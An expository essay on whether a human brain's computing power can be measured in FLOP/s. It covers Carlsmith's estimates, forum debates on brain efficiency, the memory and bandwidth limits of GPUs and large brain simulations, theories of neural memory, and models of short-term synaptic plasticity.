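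Simulating a programmable chip also takes computation. Carlsmith applies the rule of one FLOP per transistor per tick to the V100, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ticks about 10⁹ times a second, and gets 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times what the chip can deliver. Nobody would mistake this figure for the V100's capacity, because Nvidia publishes the chip's rating. A brain has no published rating that would expose the same mistake, and if the argument above is right, it could not have one.

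### The same meanings applied to a brain

Carlsmith estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes pass through a brain's synapses per second. This measures the work the brain does, but like the count of hashes, it can be converted to FLOP only after someone chooses how many FLOP each spike through a synapse counts as.

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on the level of detail, which is one reason the published estimates collected in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS. A reader points out in a comment under that page that the power needed to simulate a system can reveal little about how much computation the system itself does. Simulating three large molecules surrounded by a few thousand smaller ones takes a very powerful computer, but the molecules arguably do less meaningful computation than the processor of a 1970s home computer.

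The compute needed to match part of the nervous system depends on what counts as a match. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the compute needed to match the retina, which does some processing before sending signals to the brain. He assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, which took his robot-vision programs about 100 calculations per detection. With a million fibres in the optic nerve and ten detections per fibre per second, he got 10⁹ calculations per second. Two more recent neural-network models were built to predict the spikes of individual retinal cells. Carlsmith scales them up to the whole retina and gets 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

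The estimates for the retina differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Moravec left out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, and the later network models may be larger than they need to be. But Carlsmith suspects that part of the gap exists because Moravec aimed to match the retina's useful output, while the later models were built to reproduce its spikes.

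Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is meant to be the compute needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, but much of the evidence for it comes from the compute needed to simulate synapses. Using that evidence is legitimate as long as the simulation would perform the tasks, because simulation is then one way to match the brain's performance, though it is unlikely to be the way that needs the least compute.

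### Bricks and steel

Carlsmith uses an analogy. Someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. Their only example is an old bridge nearby. They can count its bricks if it is made of brick, or, if it is steel, try to work out how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel. Either method might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a better design would need far fewer. But if they ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, the question has no answer until they specify what they want to know.

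Carlsmith finds four things that people could mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a human brain, and a fault in each:

- Task performance alone. This is the computing power needed to do what a brain can do, by any method. An example cannot reveal the minimum, for the same reason that the old bridge cannot.
- Task performance in a brain-like way. This needs a rule about how closely the computer must resemble a brain. Carlsmith doubts that there is a non-arbitrary rule that picks out one number and still differs much from having no rule.
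- Task performance by a system that people could find. The most economical program might be one that no engineer would ever write and no training process would ever produce, so this version counts only systems within reach. It then requires answers to many further questions about which systems are within reach of which methods.
- Other analogies with human-made computers. Carlsmith thinks that these either turn into one of the versions above or bring new problems of their own.

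AI Impacts estimated the brain's FLOP/s by analogy with supercomputers. One supercomputer benchmark measures how many links in a large network a machine can follow per second. If neurons are the points in the network and synapses are the links, each spike through a synapse follows one link, and the brain follows between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. AI Impacts compared this benchmark with the FLOP/s of eight supercomputers, found a fairly steady ratio and applied it to the brain, which gave 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This estimate would be informative if brains balanced communication and arithmetic as supercomputers do, but AI Impacts did not investigate whether they do. Designers choose a supercomputer's balance to suit the programs they expect customers to run, a reason that doesn't apply to brains.

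The bridge analogy supports asking how much computing power would be enough, the modest question that Carlsmith asks in place of equivalence. For some tasks, the brain could also indicate the minimum needed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks by nearly the most efficient methods possible, using most of its resources. If he is right, the computing power needed to do what the brain does on those tasks would be close to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this, and nobody could confirm it without knowing what the best possible methods are.

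### Can a brain's operations be repurposed?

Jacob Cannell, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, thinks synaptic operations and GPU operations are comparable. His post *Brain Efficiency* examines how close the brain comes to the physical limits of computing. He counts each synaptic event as roughly one low-precision multiplication and addition, or a small handful of operations at most. On this count, a 2021 GPU has about the same throughput as a brain but uses around 300 watts, compared with the brain's 10. Cannell leaves aside "software efficiency", by which he means how well the learned algorithms suit important tasks.

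Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which offered money for checking Cannell's technical claims. In the comments, LessWrong user Max H objected to the comparison itself. A processor rated at a million FLOP/s can take any two million numbers each second, multiply them in pairs and return a million answers. No one can give a brain two million numbers to multiply in this way. An individual neuron may behave like a multiplier over some range of inputs, but it cannot multiply arbitrary numbers on request.

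Max H compared the brain to a container of gas. Even if simulating the gas in real time takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would be wrong to say that the gas particles perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In the same way, modeling a synapse may take a certain amount of arithmetic even if the brain can't do that arithmetic itself.

One of Cannell's two main replies was that people count a GPU's operations even when it wastes them. A student's first neural network may use the chip badly and contain many useless units, but this does not change the chip's FLOP/s. Cannell regards how well a brain uses its 10¹⁵ synaptic operations as a separate question about software.

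Cannell also replied that brains are more adaptable than GPUs, because a brain grows, shrinks and replaces synapses while a GPU cannot rearrange its circuits. He argued that a programmable processor's only advantage over a single-purpose chip is that people can program it after it leaves the factory, and that programmability makes it much less efficient. He thinks a brain, by rewiring itself, gets the flexibility of an FPGA with the efficiency of a single-purpose chip. Max H answered that the rules for rewiring are fixed in DNA, and that engineers with chip-design tools can arrange logic gates much more freely than a brain can rearrange neurons during its life.

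Cannell is right that the gas is a poor match for the brain, because synapses store useful information and improve with practice, while gas particles do neither. Through learning, a brain can also put the same tissue to new uses, which no hashing chip can do. In that sense a brain has reserve capacity for unfamiliar tasks.

Nobody can assign a brain's reserve capacity from outside, as an engineer loads a circuit into an FPGA, so it is not the kind of reserve that FLOP/s measures. Cannell's comparison with an FPGA also weakens his argument, because most of an FPGA's logic has no fixed list of operations. The number of additions it can perform per second depends on the circuit loaded into it. Before anyone loads a circuit, the manufacturer can state how many logic blocks the FPGA has and how fast they switch. The corresponding figures for a brain are its number of synapses and the speed of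 its neurons, neither of which is a rate of arithmetic.

The reply about wasted operations has a different problem because the brain estimate has no equivalent of a GPU's rating to measure waste against. An engineer measures how much of a GPU a program wastes by comparing the arithmetic the program does with the chip's rating, which comes from counting its circuits. The figure of 10¹⁵ for a brain is based on average firing rates, so it describes a brain already at work. A ceiling would have to use the highest rates at which neurons can fire, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to fire at close to those rates at once.

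Max H and Cannell never agreed. Max H insisted that nobody had shown that human thinking requires those 10¹⁵ operations. Cannell replied that it obviously requires some of them, and that how many depends on the software. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the debate had left him "much more skeptical" of Cannell's position. He mainly doubted Cannell's model of the minimum energy needed to send signals along wires, so his doubts do not settle whether the two kinds of operation are comparable.

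### Forecasts that separate hardware from software

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of when computers would match the processing power of a human brain. Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by about 100,000, because the brain is roughly that many times larger, and got 10¹⁴ calculations per second. In 1999, Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10¹⁶. In 2005, he estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for reproducing the brain's functions and up to 10¹⁹ for simulating a particular personality.

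Moravec and Kurzweil both knew the familiar objection that a fast computer is useless without the right software. Moravec argued that computing power was the limit on AI at the time, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter to how people would obtain the software. Their forecasts thus combined an estimate of when machines would be fast enough with reasons to expect suitable programs by then.

The brain figure depends on the efficiency of the brain's methods as well as on its hardware. Suppose evolution had wired the same kinds of neurons in a way that gave people the same abilities with a tenth of the spikes. An estimate based on counting spikes would fall from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, though the neurons themselves would be no different. A GPU's rating, by contrast, stays the same when it runs a more efficient program.

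If hardware and software can substitute for each other in simple proportion, the relationship is:

FLOP/s needed = brain figure × (efficiency of the brain's methods ÷ efficiency of the program)

Here efficiency means how much useful performance a method gets from each operation. A forecaster who sets the hardware threshold at the brain figure assumes that the ratio in brackets equals 1. With a brain figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a program 100 times less efficient than the brain's methods would need 10¹⁷, and one 100 times more efficient would need 10¹³. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every two years, each factor of 100 would move the forecast by about 13 years. In practice, extra hardware does not make up for inefficient software this smoothly, and some tasks may be impossible with a poor method on any affordable machine, which makes the threshold depend even more on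 the software.

Moravec took his figure of 100 calculations per detection from robot-vision programs and scaled it up from the retina to the whole brain, so his estimate reflects the efficiency of programmers' methods. Kurzweil's count of connections reflects the efficiency of the brain's methods. Because the two estimates assume different software, they are not rival measurements of the same threshold.

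Adding a separate allowance for progress in algorithms does not solve the problem. A forecaster who says that AI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s plus several years of better software has to say how today's programs compare with the brain's methods, because that comparison determines how much the software still has to improve. Without it, the forecaster may count the same difficulty twice or leave it out.

Engineers might be able to improve on the brain's methods. Carlsmith lists limits on evolution that engineers do not share, including slow and unreliable parts, a small genome and no chance to restart the design. Some of the brain's activity may exist only to cope with these limits, for instance when many noisy neurons represent something that one reliable number could hold. Cannell, however, sees little reason to expect enormous gains from better software, because evolution worked on the brain's wiring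 and learning rules for as long as it worked on the cells.

Cannell reasons that if the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, AI will match it only when chips are near those limits too, leaving little room for a sudden leap afterwards. But his calculation concerns the energy used per synaptic operation, not the number of operations needed. A program that needed a thousandth as many operations as a brain could reach the same performance on hardware a thousand times weaker, long before chips approached those limits.

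## Memory and processing in the same synapses

A count of operations leaves out the work of moving each number to where it is used. On a GPU, fetching a weight from main memory uses far more energy than multiplying by it, and often takes longer. A synapse doesn't have to fetch its weight, because the same structure stores and applies it. A computer meant to match a brain could therefore have enough FLOP/s but too little memory, or memory it can't read fast enough.

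### One spike at one synapse

Physiologists often break the average strength of a connection between two neurons into three factors:

average response = n × p × q

Here n is the number of sites that can release a packet of neurotransmitter, p is the probability that a spike releases a packet at any one site, and q is the voltage change that one packet causes in the receiving neuron. With 5 sites, a release probability of 0.4 and 0.2 millivolts per packet, a spike changes the voltage by 0.4 millivolts on average. All three factors depend on the physical make-up of the synapse, such as how many receptors it has, rather than on a number stored in one part of the synapse and read by another.

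These three factors determine how much current an arriving spike causes in the receiving neuron. In a computer's terms, the spike reads the weight and applies it in a single event, which takes a few milliseconds. The event can also rewrite the weight. It uses up packets, which weakens the next response, and leaves calcium behind, which strengthens that response. If the receiving neuron fires at about the same time, the synapse may also gain receptors, a change that lasts much longer.

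Signals still have to travel along axons and dendrites, which takes far more of the brain's energy than computation does. But the brain sends activity to the weights, which stay in its synapses, whereas a conventional computer sends the weights to the processor.

### The same step on a GPU

A GPU needs several steps to use one weight:

1. The weight starts in main memory, a stack of memory chips next to the processor.
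2. The processor requests a block of neighbouring bytes, and the block moves to a cache, a smaller and faster memory on the processor itself.
3. Part of the block moves to a still smaller memory beside the arithmetic units, and from there into registers.
4. An arithmetic unit multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total.
5. The chip overwrites its copy of the weight with the next one it needs. The original in main memory stays the same, and if the network is learning, the new value has to travel all the way back.

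Only the fourth step contributes to a FLOP count. In a 1977 lecture, the computer scientist John Backus called the connection between processor and memory the "von Neumann bottleneck", because everything a program uses has to pass through it. Engineers have since made the connection much wider, but they have increased the speed of arithmetic even more.

Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google published figures for the energy use of AI chips in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021). An 8-bit multiplication takes about 0.07 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory takes 250 to 450 picojoules, or roughly 30 to 55 per byte. Fetching a one-byte weight therefore takes 450 to 800 times as much energy as multiplying by it. A computer that fetched 10¹⁴ such weights every second would use 3,000 to 6,000 watts for the fetching and about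 10 watts for the multiplications and additions, while a whole brain uses about 20 watts.

Storing weights separately from where they are used can also add operations. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, a neuroscientist, points out that the brain keeps long-term memory and computing in the same place. A machine that held the same data in ordinary memory might need many extra operations to locate, address and update it. He also thinks that much of the brain's hardware might be there to store and retrieve memories, which would make it risky to estimate FLOP/s before considering memory.

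Engineers can put memory and processing together too. IBM's NorthPole chip has 256 cores, each with its own memory, and uses no memory outside the chip while running a network. People still load its weights from a file, and they can load the same file into another NorthPole. A machine that combines memory and processing can therefore still have software, so combining them cannot by itself explain why brains lack software.

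### Operations per byte

Engineers use a ratio called arithmetic intensity to predict whether a program will run out of arithmetic or memory bandwidth first:

arithmetic intensity = operations performed ÷ bytes fetched

A program that uses each one-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition performs 2 FLOP per byte. Nvidia's B200, a GPU that data centres began to install in late 2024, can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, on either integers or floating-point numbers, and read 8 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory. It needs to perform about 560 operations for each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy, so this program would leave them idle more than 99% of the time.

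A model with 10¹⁴ synapses, each using one byte and receiving one spike per second, would need three things:

- 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of arithmetic, for one multiplication and one addition per spike
- 10¹⁴ bytes per second of memory bandwidth, to read each weight once
- 10¹⁴ bytes of storage, or 100 terabytes

The table shows how many machines of each of three kinds it would take to meet each need separately. The V100 is the GPU in Carlsmith's comparison. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, to simulate a network the size of a human brain. A LineShine node has two processors, 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory.

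| | V100 | B200 | LineShine node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 100 | 13 | 13 |
| Storage | about 3,000 | 521 | 174, or 1,563 with fast memory only |

One B200 could do the arithmetic with 4% of its arithmetic capacity, but reading the weights in time would take 13 B200s and holding them would take 521. On these assumptions, storage determines the size of the machine, and the 521 chips together would have more than 10,000 times the arithmetic capacity and about 40 times the bandwidth that the model needs.

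The reason is that brains use each synapse rarely. A B200 can read its entire memory about 40 times a second, while an average synapse receives a spike once a second or less. If the average rate were 0.1 spikes per second, the low end of Carlsmith's range, the arithmetic and the reading would both fall by a factor of ten. The storage would stay the same, because a synapse keeps its weight between spikes.

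Slower memory is much cheaper and can hold all the weights, but it can't deliver them fast enough. A single solid-state drive can now hold more than 100 terabytes. At about 7 gigabytes per second, reading all the weights once would take four hours, and the model has to read them every second.

The count of 521 chips is probably too low. One byte per synapse is a common assumption, and *A real-time simulation of the human brain* uses it to estimate 10¹⁵ bytes for 10¹⁵ synapses. But a byte covers only the synapse's strength. The model also has to record which neuron each synapse leads to, which takes about 37 bits by Zador's calculation. Storing both would raise the total to about 560 terabytes, or nearly 3,000 B200s. A regular pattern of connections would need less memory, because a program could compute some of the destinations from a rule.

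The bandwidth figure is optimistic too, because chips reach their full reading speed only when they fetch long runs of neighbouring bytes. With 10¹¹ neurons, each neuron has about 1,000 outgoing synapses on average. If their weights were spread evenly over 521 chips, a spike would need only about two weights from each chip. Keeping strongly connected neurons on the same chip would reduce the problem but not remove it.

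### Sharing weights among many users

Companies that run AI models raise the arithmetic intensity by serving many people at once. Suppose B users each need the next word of an answer from the same model. The GPU fetches a weight once and multiplies it by B different numbers, one for each user. If the weights take one byte each and account for most of the traffic, then:

arithmetic intensity ≈ 2B operations per byte

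A B200 would need about 280 users to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. In practice, the GPU also has to fetch each user's intermediate results from their conversation separately, so sharing weights between users helps less when conversations are long. A GPU can also reuse a weight for a single user who submits a long document, because the model has all the words at the start and can process many of them together.

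A brain has only one stream of experience, and it cannot process the next second's sights and sounds together with this second's, because they have not happened yet and may depend on what the person does now. Several simulated copies of one brain could share a single set of weights at first. Once they learned from different experiences, their weights would diverge, and the computer would have to store and fetch a separate set for each copy.

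Sharing weights among conversations affects claims that a GPU has matched the brain. A busy GPU may come close to its FLOP/s rating, but only by using each weight it reads for hundreds of conversations, so a single conversation gets a small part of that arithmetic. A synapse has no need to share, since reading its weight requires nothing beyond the event that applies it.

### What this does to published estimates

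Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough memory and bandwidth, but not an "unrealistically extreme abundance" of them. A giant table listing the right response to every possible situation, for example, would need hardly any arithmetic but an absurd amount of memory. Carlsmith adds that FLOP/s are often not the limit in AI or brain modelling, and that one cannot tell from the estimates alone whether a particular computer could match a person.

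The assumption is reasonable for estimating how much arithmetic would be enough, but a computer that reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may still fall far short on memory. Ten V100s reach that speed but hold only about 300 gigabytes, or 0.3% of the 100 terabytes in the worked example. A program might still match human performance with far less memory than the brain's synapses seem to hold, but that would be a further claim about software.

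In another of Carlsmith's calculations, the result depends heavily on which resource is compared. Paul Christiano suggested comparing how fast the brain and a V100 move information, and guessing that they have similar computing power if those speeds are similar. On his rough figures, the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. The V100 reads 10¹² bytes per second from its memory and exchanges 3 × 10¹¹ with other chips. The V100 is faster on both measures, which would suggest that the brain has at most the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, so the same reasoning applied to memory would give a figure thousands of times higher. Carlsmith did not check these numbers closely and puts little weight on them.

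Christiano's 10¹¹ bytes per second and the 10¹⁴ in the worked example measure different traffic. If 10¹¹ neurons each fire once a second and a spike carries about 10 bits, the neurons send roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second. Each spike then reaches about 1,000 synapses, and a conventional computer has to fetch a weight for each one. Nearly all of the 10¹⁴ bytes per second is traffic that appears only when a machine with separate memory does the brain's work.

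### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares brains and computers directly, using a supercomputer benchmark that mainly tests communication. AI Impacts' FLOP/s estimate relies on the same benchmark. The computer picks a starting point in a large random network and follows the links, or edges, outwards until it has reached every point it can. Its speed is measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The search involves little arithmetic, and the computer spends most of its time accessing unpredictable places in memory or sending messages between processors.

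Counting spikes through synapses gives an estimate of 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS for the brain. The supercomputer Sequoia, then the fastest computer on the benchmark, reached 2.3 × 10¹³, just above the bottom of that range. In November 2025, a cluster of 8,192 Nvidia GPUs reached 4.1 × 10¹⁴, near the top.

Grace (2015) turned the estimate into a forecast in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*. At 2015 prices, matching the brain's TEPS would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. If prices fell by a factor of ten every four years, the cost would reach $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years (2022 to 2029). Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power implied that hardware at that price already existed, and Kurzweil's implied that it was about four years away. Taking communication into account therefore moved the date later by only a few years.

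The benchmark reflects what a brain simulation demands of a computer better than FLOP/s does, but still only loosely. The largest benchmark networks in 2015 had about 2 × 10¹² points, 20 times the number of neurons in a brain. But each point had only 32 links on average, compared with the 3,600 to 6,400 that AI Impacts calculates for a neuron, so the brain has at least five times as many links in total. The benchmark also leaves out synaptic weights, spike timing and changes in the synapses. AI Impacts describes the figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain in enough detail to include its connections and spikes.

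The brain's TEPS (traversed edges per second) score, like its FLOP/s figure, describes the work the brain already does rather than its capacity for other work. AI Impacts notes that a computer with a given TEPS score can send signals through many different networks, but nobody knows how to use a brain that flexibly.

### What limited the largest simulations

In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a model with 10¹¹ neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reproduces his statement that one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors. Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, about 10 bytes per synapse, so the program regenerated the model's anatomy at every time step, as Carlsmith reports.

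This trick works because a computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed rule that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. The program can therefore draw a neuron's connections at random, use them, discard them and recreate them exactly when the neuron next fires. The method uses extra arithmetic to save memory, which is scarcer in computers.

But a synapse that a program can recreate from a seed cannot hold anything the network has learned. Once experience changes its weight, the program has to store the new value or at least a record of the change. Izhikevich's human-sized model had as many synapses as a brain but stored none of the knowledge that a brain keeps in them. According to *large brain simulations*, that model had no plasticity, although a smaller version did.

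Feng and colleagues used the same approach 21 years later, on a far larger machine. Their network has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and they took the strengths of the connections between regions from brain scans. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on 18,432 LineShine nodes, about 1% of the nodes' combined rating of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Memory was one limit on the whole-brain model, which would not fit on fewer than 4,608 nodes. Together, those nodes have about 2.7 petabytes of memory. In a test on a small part of the brain, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 65% by leaving empty entries out of the index of connections, and to 22% by regenerating synapses from seeds. They also say memory access is the main limit on delivering spikes within each node, because each access leads to only a little computation.

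The network between nodes was another limit. The average message was 357 bytes, but the links approach full speed only with messages of several kilobytes, so sending each message separately would have used about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues therefore bundled messages heading the same way. They also made use of the time that real spikes take to travel along axons. A spike due to arrive 75 steps later can cross the computer's network while the processors do other work. These changes made the whole program between 1.6 and 3.6 times as fast as a version using standard communication software.

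Other recent projects ran into the same limits. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) name communication between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons, on both GPUs and CPUs. Each GPU's memory also limits how much of the network it can hold. Their model of 32 areas of a macaque's visual system, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 V100 GPUs. Even if each neuron fired ten times per second, the synapses would need only about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, roughly a ten-thousandth of those GPUs' peak performance.

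Golosio and colleagues project that their method could handle 2 × 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses on JUPITER, a European supercomputer. They based this figure partly on a test in which a few GPUs built their own shares of a much larger network, which tests memory use but not the exchange of spikes. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reported a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Feng and colleagues describe a model of the same size that ran on 14,012 GPUs.

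The limits these programs hit show that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a poor guide to the computer needed for a model with a brain's connections. These limits do not prove that a machine with human abilities would hit them too, since the programs copy synapses and nobody has shown that they perform human tasks. Adding learning would make memory a harder problem, because Feng and colleagues' most effective way of saving memory depends on synapses that never change. They left plasticity out because biologists do not know enough about it to set its parameters across a whole brain.

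### Do brains need a separate memory after all?

The psychologist Randy Gallistel and his co-author Adam Philip King reject the idea that synapses are the brain's main memory. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), they argue that brains must have a mechanism, like a computer's memory, that can store any value, keep it unchanged, and supply it to whatever process needs it later. They call this an addressable read-write memory because a process can find a stored value by its address and replace it with a new one.

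One of their main examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then runs almost straight back to its nest. The ant seems to keep a running total of its movements. If it walks a distance d in the direction θ, it has to update two stored values:

new x = old x + d cos θ

new y = old y + d sin θ

Another example is the scrub jay, a bird that hides food in many places and later returns first for the items most likely to spoil. To do this, it has to combine information about what it hid, where and how long ago.

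Gallistel and King think synaptic strengths are the wrong way to store such facts. A few strong pairings of two signals might strengthen a synapse as much as many weak ones, so no later process could recover the history from the strength alone. They also argue that a circuit without read-write memory would need a different state, built in advance, for every combination of values it might have to remember. With 100 possible distances and 360 directions, remembering one location requires 36,000 states, and remembering two independent locations requires 36,000², or about 1.3 billion.

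The argument is effective against a theory in which each synapse separately records how often two things have occurred together. It is weaker against groups of synapses, which can store a pattern of activity and retrieve it when another pattern appears. Suppose the pattern k stands for a hiding place and the pattern v for the food hidden there. To store the pair, the network strengthens the synapse from neuron j in the first group to neuron i in the second by vᵢkⱼ. When k occurs again, neuron i receives:

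Σⱼ (vᵢkⱼ)kⱼ = vᵢ × Σⱼ kⱼ²

The sum on the right is the same for every neuron in the second group, so the network reproduces v, apart from its overall size. A second pair stored in the same synapses interferes only to the extent that its key overlaps with k. The key serves as an address, and the network doesn't need a separate state for each possible pair. Samuel Gershman, Ila Fiete and Kazuki Irie develop this view in *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) and connect it to the memory mechanisms of current AI models.

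Food-storing birds provide some evidence for it. Selmaan Chettih and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, while chickadees hid and recovered seeds. They reported in *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird* (2024) that each act of hiding produced a distinctive pattern of activity, even when two sites were close together, and that the same pattern returned when the bird recovered that seed. The pattern behaves as a key should, although the recordings do not show where the bird stores the information that the key retrieves.

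A network can also hold a running total in activity that its connections sustain. Fruit flies track the direction they are facing with a bump of activity that moves around a ring of neurons. But activity alone may not explain how ants remember the way home. In *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory* (2022), Ioannis Pisokas and colleagues cooled ants until they stopped moving and then let them recover. The ants still headed toward home but misjudged the distance. At least part of the memory seems to have survived a severe disruption of neural activity, which would fit storage in synapses or inside cells.

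The best evidence for storage inside cells comes from the cerebellum, a region that helps to time movements. In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, Fredrik Johansson and colleagues (2014) trained neurons in ferrets by stimulating the fibres that lead to them. The cells learned to pause their firing after a delay that matched the interval used in training. The incoming stimulation did not contain the timing, so they concluded that the cell had stored the interval, which is hard to explain with a simple change in synaptic strength. But the finding covers only one type of cell learning delays of a fraction of a second. A general memory would need to store arbitrary values, and nobody has identified a molecule in neurons that does this.

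The evidence so far favours the view that synapses hold a large part of the brain's memory, but it does not rule out a further store inside neurons. Gallistel has suggested that such a store might use a molecule like RNA, which can hold 2 bits per unit. If every neuron used a million units, 10¹¹ neurons could hold 25,000 terabytes, 250 times the figure in the worked example. A computer would need about 130,000 B200s to store that much. The brain would still not have a von Neumann bottleneck, because each neuron would use memory stored inside itself.

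## Short-term synaptic change, between running and learning

A GPU can read a trained model's weights billions of times without changing them, whereas each spike that reaches a synapse changes how that synapse responds to the next one. These short-lived changes are part of how a brain runs, but they also leave a record of recent activity, which makes it hard to separate running from learning.

### Depression and facilitation

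Short-term plasticity takes two main forms. In depression, a synapse's response weakens over a burst of spikes because each spike releases some of the packets of neurotransmitter that the synapse keeps ready, and replacing them can take up to a second or so. In facilitation, the response grows because calcium left over from one spike adds to the calcium that the next one lets in, which raises the chance that the synapse will release a packet. Hennig (2013) points out in *Theoretical models of synaptic short term plasticity* that the same mechanisms can weaken the response at one synapse and strengthen it at another.

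In the late 1990s the neuroscientists Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram described both effects with two changing quantities:

- x is the fraction of the synapse's neurotransmitter that is available. In a rested synapse it is 1.
- u is the fraction of the available neurotransmitter that a spike releases. It stands in for the leftover calcium, and falls to 0 between widely spaced spikes.

When a spike arrives, the model goes through three steps, in which U is a constant:

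1. The fraction released jumps: u → u + U(1 − u)
2. The synapse releases r = u × x
3. The supply drops: x → x − r

Between spikes, u decays and x recovers, each at its own speed. After a gap of Δt they are:

u → u × e^(−Δt/τf)

x → 1 − (1 − x) × e^(−Δt/τd)

Here τf is the time constant of facilitation and τd is the time constant of recovery from depression. The current in the receiving neuron is proportional to A × r, where A is the synapse's underlying strength. *Short-term plasticity*, a page in the manual for the spiking-neuron simulator Brian, lets u decay to U instead of 0 and calculates the release before the jump. The two versions give identical releases.

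In their 2013 review *Short-term synaptic plasticity*, Tsodyks and Si Wu illustrate the model with two synapses. The depressing one has U = 0.45, τd = 750 milliseconds and τf = 50 milliseconds. The facilitating one has U = 0.15, τd = 50 milliseconds and τf = 750 milliseconds. Suppose five spikes reach each synapse at intervals of 50 milliseconds. At the depressing synapse, the first spike releases 0.45 of the supply and leaves 0.55. By the second spike the supply has recovered only to 0.58, so the release falls to 0.31, even though u has risen to 0.54.

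| Spike | Depressing: x before | u | Released | Facilitating: x before | u | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If both synapses have the same A, the depressing one is three times as strong as the other on the first spike but only one-fifth as strong on the fifth spike. A file with one weight per synapse could not represent this reversal.

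### Extra operations and extra memory

A simulation can update a synapse only when a spike arrives, because the formulas give the decay over any gap in one step. Each update takes 14 additions, subtractions and multiplications, plus two exponentials. If each exponential counts as ten FLOP, as Izhikevich assumed when he counted the operations in neuron models, an update takes 34 FLOP, compared with one for a synapse of fixed strength.

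Updating u and x only when a spike arrives takes about 34 FLOP per spike, which is within Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through synapse. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*, Pearlmutter, a computer scientist, said that a one-FLOP model leaves out the dependence on recent spikes. He was unsure what including it would add but guessed that it might not be much, since a synapse probably stores very little information about its own state. The total stays low only if the program skips the time between spikes. Updating u and x at 10¹⁴ synapses every millisecond would need about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the decay alone, compared with 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for updates at one spike per second.

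Memory needs grow too, because each synapse now has two changing numbers, x and u, and three constants, U, τd and τf, in addition to its weight. At one byte each, the 100 terabytes in the earlier example become 600, and storing them takes 3,125 B200s instead of 521. Each spike also requires the computer to read six bytes and write two, so memory traffic rises eightfold and requires 100 B200s instead of 13. One B200 could still, in theory, do the arithmetic.

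In the model, u and x depend only on the spikes of the sending neuron, so all the synapses on an axon would go through the same states if they had the same constants. A program could then store one pair of numbers per neuron instead of a thousand pairs. But Abbott and Regehr (2004), in *Synaptic computation*, report that synapses from one neuron can show widely different forms of plasticity. Markram, Yun Wang and Tsodyks found in 1998 that a single axon can have depressing synapses on one kind of target and facilitating synapses on another. A few pairs of numbers per neuron might cover this, unless random release matters. Some connections have only one release site, which either releases a packet of transmitter or doesn't, so two synapses that received the same spikes can end up with different supplies of it.

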